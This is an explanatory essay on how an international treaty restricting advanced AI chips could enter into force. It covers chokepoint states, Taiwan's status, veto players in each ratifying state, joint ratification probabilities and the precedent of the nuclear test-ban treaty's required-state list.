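# Entry into force when every chipmaking state must ratify an AI treaty

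## Chipmaking states and the rules that bring a treaty into force

Companies train the most capable AI systems on specialised chips, and only a few firms in a few countries can make those chips or the machines and materials needed to produce them. Several researchers have therefore proposed that governments restrain dangerous AI development through an international agreement on who may buy the chips, where they may be located and what their owners may run on them. Such an agreement would depend on chokepoint states, which are states whose firms supply a part of the advanced-chip supply chain that others cannot soon replace.

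The drafters would have to decide how many of these states must join before the treaty binds any of them. A treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Many treaties contain a minimum participation rule, a clause that delays entry into force until a stated number, share or list of states has ratified. The strictest form, the all-must-ratify rule, requires ratification by every state on a list. Under this rule, a chip treaty would not enter into force if even one listed state, such as South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, failed to ratify.

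### From signature to entry into force

Negotiators adopt a text and their governments sign it. Signing a significant treaty does not yet bind a state to the treaty's duties. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the standard code on the subject (which the United States signed but never ratified), a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while its ratification is pending. After signing, the government seeks whatever approval its own law requires, usually from a legislature.

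A parliament's vote gives the government permission to ratify the treaty, though newspapers often report the vote itself as ratification. Ratification is an act between states, in which the government issues a formal instrument and deposits it with the depositary, the state or official that counts ratifications. A government can withhold the instrument even after its parliament approves the treaty, and the state is then not counted. Some states call the instrument an acceptance or approval, and a state that never signed can usually accede, with the same legal effect.

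Once the required number of states have deposited their ratifications, the treaty usually enters into force after a waiting period, often of one to six months. It then binds only the states that have deposited. A state that ratifies later joins after a short wait of its own.

The simplest threshold is a number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, with each state counting equally. A share rule weights states by some quantity. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, for example, required governments holding 65 per cent of the fund's quotas to join in 1944. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Treaties commonly combine these rules. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of global emissions, and the Non-Proliferation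 Treaty on nuclear weapons needed three named governments and forty others.

A share rule fits chips badly because countries supply different parts of the chip supply chain, whereas a tonne of emissions from one country can stand in for a tonne from another. If the rule weighted states by their output of advanced processors, Taiwan would fill most of the quota alone, and the Netherlands, whose machines make that output possible, would count for almost nothing. A drafter who wants to ensure that the chokepoint states join therefore has reason to name them in the treaty.

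Drafters can also leave out an entry rule. The Vienna Convention's strict default then applies, and the treaty enters into force when every state that took part in negotiating it has consented to be bound.

### Which states are chokepoints

Most accounts arrive at five or six candidates.

| State | What its firms supply | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, manufacturing tools | Nvidia, Synopsys, Cadence, Applied Materials |
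| Taiwan | Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC |
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns | ASML |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung |
| Japan | Tools, wafers, light-sensitive coatings | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Zeiss, Trumpf |

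Very few companies carry out several of these steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the chain as it stood in late 2025. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for fabricating their most advanced processors, mostly on a process that probably only two or three plants support. ASML is the sole maker of EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chain with nuclear trade. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three.

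Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries where those companies are based. He leaves Germany out, although he counts advanced optics among the chokepoints. Both choices are defensible, because whether Germany belongs on the list depends on how far back along the supply chain the drafter looks. The German firm Zeiss sells its mirrors to ASML, so if the aim is to keep finished EUV machines away from outsiders, Dutch export licences are enough. If the aim is also to stop anyone from building a second ASML, the drafter needs to include Germany and, by the same reasoning, perhaps Austria, where a leading maker of the machines that write chip masks is based.

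The list of chipmaking states also depends on whether it is based on where companies have their headquarters or where their factories are. Micron, the third maker of high-bandwidth memory, is an American company that makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan, and Taiwan's TSMC now has a plant in Arizona. A duty to inspect factories falls on the state where the factory is, while a duty to restrict a company's sales may fall on the state where it has its headquarters, so the two duties produce somewhat different lists.

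"Cannot soon replace" also doesn't specify a number of years, and an annex freezes the list on the day negotiators adopt it. The test-ban treaty's list of 44 states still comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor tables of the mid-1990s. Belfield thinks the concentration of chipmaking is unlikely to change for the foreseeable future, because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and rivals have failed to break several near-monopolies despite their high profit margins. This argument is reasonable for the West's suppliers but weaker for China, whose government has strong reasons to pay for substitutes whatever the margin.

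If China belongs on the list, it is for a different reason from the other states. The advanced-chip industry elsewhere does not need Chinese lithography or memory, though it does need Chinese gallium and rare earths, which are another sort of chokepoint. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. A treaty without China would leave this source of chips outside all control, and it would become more valuable as the treaty restricted the other sources.

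The two proposals give China different roles. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would grow out of the export controls that Washington imposed in October 2022, chiefly to keep advanced chips from China, so it treats China as a state that might later earn access. MIRI's draft makes China a co-founder. Adding China as a founder turns a suppliers' agreement into something closer to an arms-control treaty between rivals.

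### Taiwan cannot ordinarily ratify

Most states do not recognise Taiwan, the most important fabricator of AI chips, as a state. The People's Republic has held China's seat at the United Nations since General Assembly Resolution 2758 of 1971, and the Secretary-General, who serves as depositary for most large multilateral treaties, follows that decision. When Taiwan tried to join the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2007, the UN refused its instrument. If an AI treaty with the same depositary required ratification by every state on a list that included Taiwan, it could never enter into force, even if Taipei wanted to ratify it.

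Ratification by Beijing would not make up for Taiwan's absence from the treaty. Beijing might declare that its consent covered Taiwan, but its inspectors and export officials have no authority in TSMC's plants there.

As a workaround, Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its sites to inspection, much as it accepts nuclear safeguards through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They describe Taiwan as keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, which is not quite right. The government in Taipei signed in 1968 and deposited its ratification in Washington in 1970, while it still held China's UN seat. Taiwan is therefore honouring a commitment it made in the ordinary way, so the precedent is somewhat weaker support for an arrangement that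 Taiwan would never have ratified.

A chip treaty could also admit "separate customs territories", the status under which Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization, or make its entry into force conditional on a side agreement with Taiwan's authorities. Either option would need the consent of the negotiating states, and if China is one of them, Beijing would have a say in the wording. Including China therefore makes it harder to include Taiwan in any form that Taipei would accept.

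### The entry clauses in actual AI texts

Published AI treaty proposals tend to have undemanding rules for entry into force, or leave those rules open.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the UN Secretary-General receives the second instrument of ratification. Any two states, such as Iceland and Uruguay, could therefore bring it into force, and it would at first bind only them. Each later state would come under the ban on the 30th day after depositing its own instrument. The clause counts only instruments of "ratification", though the draft elsewhere allows acceptance and approval. Japan and the Netherlands often deposit acceptances, so negotiators would need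 to fix the wording. The low threshold lets the treaty start quickly but gives early joiners no assurance that other states will join.

The framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only one of these texts that governments have signed. It belongs to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By June 2026 it had twenty signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

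Among the chokepoint states, the United States and Japan had signed that convention without ratifying it. South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany were not listed individually, although the EU's ratification covers Dutch and German territory for matters within the EU's competence. Drafters of a chip treaty would face the same question of whether to list the two countries, the EU, or all three. The EU's pace is discouraging. It took twenty months to join, even though it needed little new law for private companies because it plans to apply the convention's rules to them through its existing AI Act. But governments may have felt no urgency about a convention of this kind, so their pace on it is a poor guide to what they would do in an emergency.

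MIRI's draft has fifteen articles, and none of them covers signature, ratification or entry into force. Yet two of its timetables run from entry into force. States have 120 days to locate their large chip clusters and gather them into declared facilities, and the first review conference meets after three years. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration with many details unsettled, so the omission may not be deliberate. The draft does specify that an Executive Council will govern. The council begins with only the United States and China, acts by consensus and can amend the agreement without any other state's vote. Scher and colleagues expect those two countries to draw in nearly all the others.

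As it stands, the draft would fall under the Vienna Convention's default, which requires every state that negotiated a treaty to ratify it. If only the United States and China negotiated the text, their two ratifications would bring it into force. If they invited the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to join the negotiations, all six would have to ratify, and the drafters would have unintentionally adopted something close to an all-must-ratify rule.

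None of these three texts is designed to require ratification by every chipmaking state. The wider debate has focused on other questions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals since 2023 by risk threshold, form of regulation and type of agreement, and reports that the campaign group PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the EU. Belfield comes closer to a chipmakers' treaty when he writes that his agreement "only needs the active participation of a small group", but he is describing what would make the controls effective, not what would bring the agreement into force. Requiring every chipmaking state to ratify is a design option whose nearest precedent is the test-ban treaty, and no chip treaty with such a rule is known to be under negotiation.

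### Needed in practice and required in law

Chip controls can depend on a state even if the treaty can enter into force without its ratification. Under MIRI's draft, any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between two parties, needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the Dutch company ASML could not ship a machine to South Korea unless both the United States and China agreed. That control works only if the Dutch government enforces it. Yet if the United States and China had negotiated the treaty alone, it would enter into force whether or not the Netherlands joined.

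States can also cooperate without a treaty. The American export controls began largely as a unilateral measure, and as Belfield points out, they rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which have gone along because of alliance politics and their own worries about China. These governments cooperate through national licensing decisions, which don't require them to deposit an instrument of ratification. This is almost the only route open to Taiwan. However, a government can reverse a licensing policy more easily than it can leave a treaty.

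A state can ratify the treaty and still license exports carelessly, or later withdraw. Miotti's draft lets a party withdraw on six months' notice and MIRI's on twelve. Under the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number that first brought it into force, unless the text provides otherwise. An all-must-ratify rule therefore ensures that every chokepoint state is a party when the treaty takes effect, but drafters need a separate clause if they want the treaty to depend on those states remaining parties.

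## Veto players inside each ratifying state

In most chokepoint states, the government needs domestic consent before it can deposit its ratification. The legislature may have to vote, and a coalition partner may have to agree before the treaty reaches that vote. In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Under an all-must-ratify rule, the treaty can enter into force only if the veto players in every listed state agree. To judge how demanding the rule is, a drafter has to count those players and identify which ones add an obstacle that the others don't.

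### How to count veto players

The usual method for identifying veto players comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Tsebelis starts with the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires, such as a president and the chambers of a legislature. If the same parties always supply a chamber's majority, he replaces the chamber with those parties, because each can end the majority by leaving it. If majorities shift from vote to vote, no single party's agreement is necessary, so he keeps the chamber as one collective player. Finally, in a step he calls absorption, he removes any player that would block only what others already block.

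When French President Mitterrand faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. When the president and the majority belong to the same camp, the need for the president's signature is no obstacle, so Tsebelis does not count him as a veto player.

The veto players in the United States are harder to count. Tsebelis counts the presidency, the House and the Senate as three players because American parties don't vote as disciplined blocs. If they did, a party that held all three would be a single veto player. The three players' views move closer together or further apart with each election.

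### A worked example on one line

Suppose a line from 0 to 100 measures how strictly governments control advanced chips, where 0 means no controls and 100 means a complete ban on making them. In this invented example, today's national export controls, without a treaty, sit at 20.

Each player has an ideal point on the line and accepts any treaty closer to that point than the status quo is. A player with an ideal point of 40 is 20 points from the status quo, so it accepts any treaty between 20 and 60. In general, a player with an ideal point *i* above 20 accepts treaties between 20 and 2*i* − 20. The treaties that every player accepts make up what Tsebelis calls the winset of the status quo.

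| Player added | Ideal point | Treaties it accepts | Winset after it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60 |
| B | 50 | 20 to 80 | 20 to 60 |
| C | 70 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 60 |
| D | 45 | 20 to 70 | 20 to 60 |
| E | 30 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |

Among A, B and C, A wants the least change, so it sets the upper limit on a treaty's strictness. D's ideal point lies between those of A and C, and D accepts everything A accepts, so A and C absorb it. Adding E halves the winset, because E rejects every treaty stricter than 40. A treaty at 55, which the first four players would accept, now fails. If E's ideal point were 10, E would want looser controls than today's and would reject any treaty that tightened them, so the winset would be empty.

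Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because the winset contains only treaties that every player accepts. Even if the new player is an enthusiast with an ideal point of 90, who would accept everything above 20, the winset would still stop at 60.

A strict state that makes ratification no harder could still block a later amendment. A and C absorb any player between them, whatever the status quo, but a player at 90 can be ignored only while controls are loose. If controls had reached 80 and A, B and C wanted to relax them to 70, the player at 90 would refuse.

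A real treaty also covers matters other than strictness, such as inspections and compensation for firms that lose sales. Tsebelis extends absorption to any number of such dimensions, but a player is then absorbed only if its position lies among the others' on all dimensions taken together. A party with moderate views on strictness may have extreme views on foreign inspectors, and it would then count as a separate obstacle.

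### One set of veto players across all the states

Now suppose that A and B are American, C is Japanese, D is South Korean and E is a small party in the Dutch governing coalition. The arithmetic does not change, because all five players judge the same text and, under the all-must-ratify rule, a refusal by any of them keeps the treaty from entering into force. Each state's winset is the overlap of what its own veto players accept, and the treaty's winset is the overlap of those national winsets. The treaty can therefore enter into force only if every veto player in every listed state prefers it to the status quo. If the small Dutch party can stop Dutch ratification, it has as much power to stop the treaty as the American president does.

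Absorption also works across borders. The South Korean player adds no constraint because its position lies between those of an American player and a Japanese player. A treaty that many states must ratify may therefore face fewer separate obstacles than there are parliaments.

The rule that extra veto players never help holds only when the treaty's content and membership stay the same. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse 2007) points out that adding a country differs from adding a domestic veto player, because the new country's government also helps write the treaty. Its bargaining can move the treaty from one point in the winset to another. A new member can also make the treaty more valuable. A player who would reject chip controls without the Netherlands might accept the same controls if the Netherlands joined, because they would work better.

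Tsebelis uses European integration to show what happens when governments lose individual vetoes. Before the Single European Act took effect in 1987, every member government could in practice block a decision in the Council of Ministers. The act introduced qualified majority voting, which turned a dozen veto players into one collective player, and the member states then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The governments had also agreed on a programme and a deadline, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause. An all-must-ratify rule does the opposite by giving each listed state a veto.

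### How negotiators fit the text to the veto players

So far the text has been a given. In practice, governments write it with the later vote in mind. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at another, with the legislators, parties and interest groups whose approval the agreement will need at home. The agreements that those people would approve form the state's "win-set", and governments can strike a deal only where their win-sets overlap. (A government with a difficult legislature may also win better terms by pointing to it.)

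In the worked example, negotiators who know about E would not sign a treaty at 55, but they might sign one at 38, which all five players would ratify. An observer who counted failed ratifications would find none, even though E had removed about half of the extra strictness the treaty could have had. In the formal model that Mansfield and colleagues use, ratification never fails as long as everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Veto players have their effect earlier, when governments settle for a weaker agreement or reach none.

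Governments can win some consent by paying for it. The Dutch government could, for example, ask its partners to compensate ASML for lost sales. Mansfield and colleagues allow for such payments and find that they aren't enough to get a treaty past many veto players. A government will pay at most what it gains from the agreement, and each additional opponent raises the total payment needed.

Ratifications do fail, though, mostly because negotiators misjudged a veto player. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) reports, from interviews with American officials who negotiate investment treaties, that a partner's failure to ratify usually surprises them. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992. The US Senate approved it quickly, but the Russian parliament still had not almost twenty years later, and a State Department official complained of "unspecified concerns"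 there that nobody could have anticipated. Elections add to the difficulty because they can replace veto players after negotiators have fixed the text. Under an all-must-ratify rule, each government has to judge the politics of every other listed state as well as its own.

### Approval in five chokepoint states

The table shows whose approval a treaty would need and who held those positions in early October 2026. The last column applies Tsebelis's counting rule and uses party membership as a stand-in for views on chip controls.

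| State | Approving bodies | Majority needed | Control after the latest elections | Absorbed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President, Senate | Two-thirds of senators present | Republican president; Republicans won a 53–47 Senate majority in 2024 | Most Republican senators, by the president; Democrats are not absorbed |
| Japan | Cabinet, Diet | Simple majority; the lower house prevails if the upper house disagrees or takes over 30 days | Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won 316 of 465 lower-house seats in February 2026; no LDP majority in the upper house | Cabinet and lower house count as one; the upper house can only delay |
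| South Korea | President, National Assembly | Simple majority, with more than half the members present | Democratic Party holds the presidency (2025) and an Assembly majority (2024) | President and Assembly majority count as one |
| Netherlands | Government, both chambers | Simple majority in each; two-thirds if the treaty departs from the constitution | Minority coalition of D66, CDA and VVD took office in February 2026 with 66 of 150 lower-house seats | CDA, if its view lies between those of its partners; opposition parties are not absorbed |
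| Taiwan | President and cabinet, Legislative Yuan | Simple majority | Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) president; KMT and Taiwan People's Party together outnumber the DPP in the legislature elected in 2024 | None |

Japan and South Korea each come close to having a single veto player. In Japan, Tsebelis would also count the LDP's coalition partner as a veto player, although the LDP doesn't need that party's votes in the lower house. Taiwan cannot ordinarily ratify the treaty, but any binding undertaking would probably need approval from its legislature, which the president's opponents control.

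The United States has the highest formal threshold. If all 100 senators vote, the 53 Republicans need 14 others to reach the required two-thirds majority of 67. No plausible result in the elections of 3 November 2026 would give either party two-thirds. The government sometimes avoids this threshold by submitting an agreement to both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation, as it does with trade agreements. That route lowers the majority needed in the Senate but makes the House a veto player. Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may need a new law, which the House would have to pass, before officials can enforce it.

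A treaty can also stall in the Senate without meeting a veto. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), report that a quarter of the multilateral treaties the United States signs never complete the ratification process. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea convention to the Senate in 1994. At times more than two-thirds of senators supported it, but the Senate never gave its consent. Kelley and Pevehouse attribute such cases to a shortage of debating time, which leaders prefer to spend on domestic bills. Opponents too few to defeat a treaty can threaten to prolong the debate, which would use more of that time. The Senate can also move fast. In 2003 it approved the admission of new NATO members within about two months of signature. The president and the Senate's leaders would have to care enough about a chip treaty to give it time they could spend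 on other business.

The Dutch coalition lacks a majority in either chamber, so it needs opposition votes. Scholars disagree about whether opposition parties count as veto players under a minority government. Tsebelis does not count them, because he assumes that such a government sits near the political centre, controls what comes to a vote and can find some party that prefers its proposal to the status quo. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, objects that parties also care about elections. An opposition party may refuse a treaty it mildly prefers, because voters would credit the government.

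Ganghof expresses this reluctance as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance a party will accept between its ideal point and the new policy, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In the worked example, an opposition party with an ideal point of 40 is 20 points from the status quo. If it cared only about policy, its ratio would be 1 and it would accept treaties from 20 to 60. With a ratio of 0.6, it would accept a distance of only 12 points, or treaties from 28 to 52. The government would then have to offer a treaty closer to what the opposition party wants. This effect might not arise for a treaty on a technical subject with little public attention, but it probably would for an AI treaty that restricted the country's most valuable company.

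### Evidence from trade, investment and environmental treaties

Researchers have tested whether states with more veto players make fewer treaties, though never on a treaty like this one. Mansfield and colleagues studied preferential trade agreements among 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. For every pair of states in every year, about 340,000 observations, they checked whether the pair entered an agreement the following year. They measured veto players with an index from 0 to 1 that rises when more branches of government can check the executive and when rival parties control those branches.

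Raising one state's score from the average to the highest in the sample cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than 50 per cent, and raising both states' scores cut it by more than 75 per cent. These estimates control for each state's regime type and economic size, the pair's trade and alliances, and several other factors. The increase in score is large, from an average of about 0.18, which is low partly because the sample includes many autocracies, to a maximum of about 0.7. The differences among the five states in the table are probably much smaller.

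Haftel and Thompson's study bears more directly on entry into force. They measured the months from signature until both partners had ratified for 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, signed by 176 states between 1959 and 2007. A bilateral treaty is in effect an all-must-ratify treaty with two states. Haftel and Thompson scored each state's formal hurdles to ratification from 0, where the legislature has no vote, to 3, where it must approve by a supermajority, and assumed that the partner with the higher score determines how long ratification takes.

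Higher hurdles slowed entry into force, and a score one standard deviation above the average lowered the rate for pending treaties by more than 25 per cent. The model predicts that almost all treaties will be in force within five years with a score of 0, and about half with a score of 2, which means a simple majority in two chambers. The broader index of political constraints, which resembles the one in the trade study, had a smaller effect of about 8 per cent.

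If the slower partner determines the expected delay, adding South Korea or the Netherlands would not change it, because the United States already has the maximum score of 3. This assumption may be a fair approximation for two states, but it is less convincing for six, since any of them might run into trouble that isn't apparent from its formal rules.

For multilateral treaties, the evidence is more mixed. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, examined whether and when some 160 countries ratified 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Requiring legislative approval had no significant effect in itself, but requiring a supermajority significantly reduced the odds of ratifying in a given year, by about a third (coefficient −0.39). They checked that the United States alone did not account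 for this result, but it is the only one of the five states in the table that ordinarily requires a supermajority.

Spilker and Koubi also found that "hard" treaties had about 24 per cent lower odds of ratification. They call a treaty hard if it has at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. A chip treaty with numerical limits and inspections would count as hard. In their model, a soft treaty that needs a simple majority is more than twice as likely to be ratified in a given year as a hard treaty that needs a supermajority.

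The main contrary evidence is Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann's *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements in a panel of democracies* (2017). They counted the new treaties that 99 democracies concluded each year from 1975 to 2010 and tested four measures of veto players. Three showed no association with the number of treaties, and the fourth showed a negative association significant only at the 10 per cent level. The number of bodies whose approval the constitution requires also made no detectable difference.

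Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann suggest that two opposite motives may cancel out. Governments that face few checks at home may join treaties to make their promises credible, while heavily constrained governments may join them to put pressure on domestic opponents. The second motive matters only if a government can conclude a treaty more easily than pass a law on the same subject, which is unlikely for an American treaty that needs the votes of 67 senators.

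The study also pools every kind of treaty deposited with the United Nations. Many of these arouse no opposition, and a veto player with no objection doesn't reduce the treaty count. The result is good evidence that the number of veto players in a country is a poor predictor of its treaty-making, but weaker evidence about what happens when a demanding treaty reaches a body that opposes it. Together, the studies give stronger support to the claim that supermajority rules hinder ratification than to the claim that every additional approving body does.

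### The difficulty of measuring preferences

Ganghof's main criticism is that the theory depends on what veto players want, which researchers can rarely observe. Tsebelis tested the theory on European labour laws and found that governments passed fewer of them when their parties stood further apart. He measured those distances using experts' fixed placements of parties on a general left–right scale. Ganghof notes that much of the result depends on four exceptional governments, three of them unusually long-lived. He also argues that a failed test would probably have discredited the left–right scores rather than the theory, so the successful test doesn't confirm the theory either.

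The problem is worse for chips, because a party's position on taxes or welfare is a poor guide to whether it would let foreign inspectors into a chip plant, and most parties have never had to take a position on that. The absorbed players in the table are therefore guesses based on party labels. Courts are even harder to place. Tsebelis expects them to be absorbed, because politicians appoint judges whose views they know. Ganghof replies that judges work under different constraints, and he cites German tax policy, where the constitutional court insisted on equal treatment of different kinds of income, which the parties found too costly.

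Preferences can also change quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs too, although neither favoured lower taxes for the rich in principle. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. The Australian Senate could have blocked the cuts but did not, because the opposition there had come to the same view. A serious AI accident might similarly change the preferences of veto players in chokepoint states, and a count made beforehand would then be a poor guide to how they would vote.

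## Combining separate chances of ratification

Counting veto players shows who could stop a treaty, but not how likely they are to all let it through. A drafter who can estimate, even roughly, how likely each state is to ratify can combine those estimates into a joint probability, the chance that every listed state ratifies. The percentages and waiting times in the worked examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

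### The product rule

Suppose a chip treaty lists five states, perhaps the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, and each has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, whatever the others do. In 1,000 repetitions, the United States would ratify in about 800. Japan would also ratify in about 640 of those, South Korea in 512 of those 640, the Netherlands in 410 of those 512, and Germany in 328 of those 410. The chance that all five ratify is therefore about 33 per cent.

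In general, the chance that two events both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given that the first has happened. When the events are independent, the first tells you nothing about the second, so you can simply multiply the separate chances. For *n* states that each have a chance *p*, the result is *p* to the power *n*, and 0.8 to the power 5 is 0.328. A sixth state at 80 per cent would lower the figure to 26 per cent. For the five-state treaty to have an even chance, each state would need a chance of 87 per cent. (States' decisions may also share causes, in which case simple multiplication gives the wrong answer.)

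The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied this calculation to a federal development programme in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of their book *Implementation*, they counted the points at which somebody had to give clearance and found that the chance of success falls sharply as the number of points grows, even under nearly ideal conditions. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the result depends on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis.

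Both objections apply to the chip treaty. Nobody has data from which to estimate a state's chance of ratifying one, and small errors in the guesses greatly change the joint probability. If each state's true chance were 70 per cent, the joint probability would be 17 per cent, but at 90 per cent it would be 59 per cent. The product rule is more useful for comparing treaty designs than for predicting whether a particular treaty will enter into force.

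### Several hurdles in each state

An analyst might calculate each state's 80 per cent chance of ratification from the stages of its domestic procedure. Suppose that in every state the treaty must pass the cabinet, the lower house and the upper house, with a 93 per cent chance at each. The chance of passing all three is 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93, or 80 per cent. The chance of passing all 15 stages across five states is 0.93 to the power 15, or 34 per cent, which matches the earlier result apart from rounding.

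This method understates the chance if it counts absorbed veto players as separate hurdles. Suppose the party that controls the cabinet also controls the lower house, and the house approves every treaty the cabinet approves. Once the cabinet has agreed, the chance of passing the house is 100 per cent rather than 93. If the same is true in all five states, only ten hurdles remain, and the joint probability is 48 per cent instead of 34. The analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of approval at each step given that the treaty has passed every earlier one.

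### The least likely state

Five states would rarely be equally likely to ratify. Suppose four each have a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and the fifth, where the government lacks a majority, has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all five ratify is then 41 per cent.

| Change | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| None (four states at 95%, one at 50%) | 41% |
| Raise one strong state from 95% to 99% | 42% |
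| Raise all four strong states to 100% | 50% |
| Raise the weak state from 50% to 70% | 57% |

The probability that all five states ratify cannot exceed the probability that the least likely one does. Even if diplomats made the other four certain to ratify, the joint probability would rise by only nine percentage points.

The comparison between the weak state and one strong state is a little unfair because it sets a rise of 20 points against a rise of four. Even for rises of equal size, though, the weak state is the better target. Each point added there raises the joint probability by 0.81 points, compared with 0.43 for a point added to one strong state. Diplomats should therefore concentrate on the weak state unless persuasion there takes about twice as much effort per point, which it may if the opposition is entrenched.

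When states' chances of ratifying differ, a calculation based on their average chance overstates the joint probability. The five chances average 86 per cent, and five states at exactly 86 per cent would have a joint probability of 47 per cent, but multiplying the five separate chances gives 41 per cent.

### How long five ratifications take

"An 80 per cent chance of ratifying" could mean by the end of next year or at any time in the future. One way to include time is to assume that each state's wait follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months. A state that has not yet ratified then has about an 8 per cent chance of doing so in the coming month, however long it has already taken.

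With five states pending, the first ratification takes an average of 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4 months. Four states are then pending, so the next takes an average of 12 ÷ 4, or 3 months. The remaining gaps average 4, 6 and 12 months, which brings the expected wait for all five to 27.4 months. The wait between the fourth and fifth ratifications accounts for 12 of those months, although all pending states are equally likely to ratify in any given month.

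The chance that one state has ratified within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/12). Raising that to the fifth power gives the chance that all five have.

| Months since signature | One given state has ratified | All five have ratified |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 10% |
| 24 | 86% | 48% |
| 36 | 95% | 77% |
| 60 | 99% | 97% |

In this model, each state has an 80 per cent chance of having ratified after about 19 months, and the chance that all of them have done so by then is again 33 per cent. But every state ratifies eventually, so the chance that they all eventually ratify is 100 per cent. A drafter given a low figure should ask what date it refers to.

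One slow state lengthens the expected wait, much as one state that is unlikely to ratify lowers the odds that all will. If four states have a mean wait of 12 months and the fifth has a mean of 36, the expected wait for all five is 44 months, only about eight months longer than the slow state's average. A mean of 12 months may also be too optimistic, since Haftel and Thompson found that states were slow to ratify many investment treaties.

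### What a failed vote or a signature reveals

Governments can usually bring a treaty back for another vote after a defeat. Suppose each state votes once a year until it ratifies, with an 80 per cent chance of success each time. After two years, each state has a 96 per cent chance of having ratified, and the chance that all of them have ratified is 82 per cent. After three years, the chance that all have ratified is 96 per cent.

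Those figures assume that a state's chance of ratifying is the same after a defeat as before it. But the 20 per cent chance of failure might instead be the chance that a state is permanently opposed. Repeated votes would then not help, and the joint probability would stay at 33 per cent. Both assumptions give the same odds for the first round of votes, so that round alone cannot show which is right.

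Signatures provide evidence before ratification, because a state's chance of ratifying should rise once it has signed if governments sign only what they expect to ratify. Suppose each state's original 80 per cent chance combines an 85 per cent chance of signing with a 94 per cent chance of ratifying after signature. Before anyone signs, the chance that all five ratify is still 33 per cent. After all five sign, it is 0.94 to the power 5, or 73 per cent. Because all five must ratify, a single firm refusal to sign leaves the treaty almost no chance of entering into force, even if the other four sign.

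### The test-ban treaty's 44 required states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, is the best real test of these ideas. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a disarmament campaigner who followed the talks in Geneva, describes how the list arose. The negotiators paid little attention to entry into force until the final months, because in earlier treaties the clause had been settled easily at the end. Many delegations wanted to require a set number of ratifications from any states. Russia, China and the United Kingdom insisted on binding eight particular states: the five recognised nuclear powers (themselves, the United States and France) and three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). Naming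 only those eight would have seemed to grant the three outsiders a special status, so diplomats looked for a longer list that happened to include all eight.

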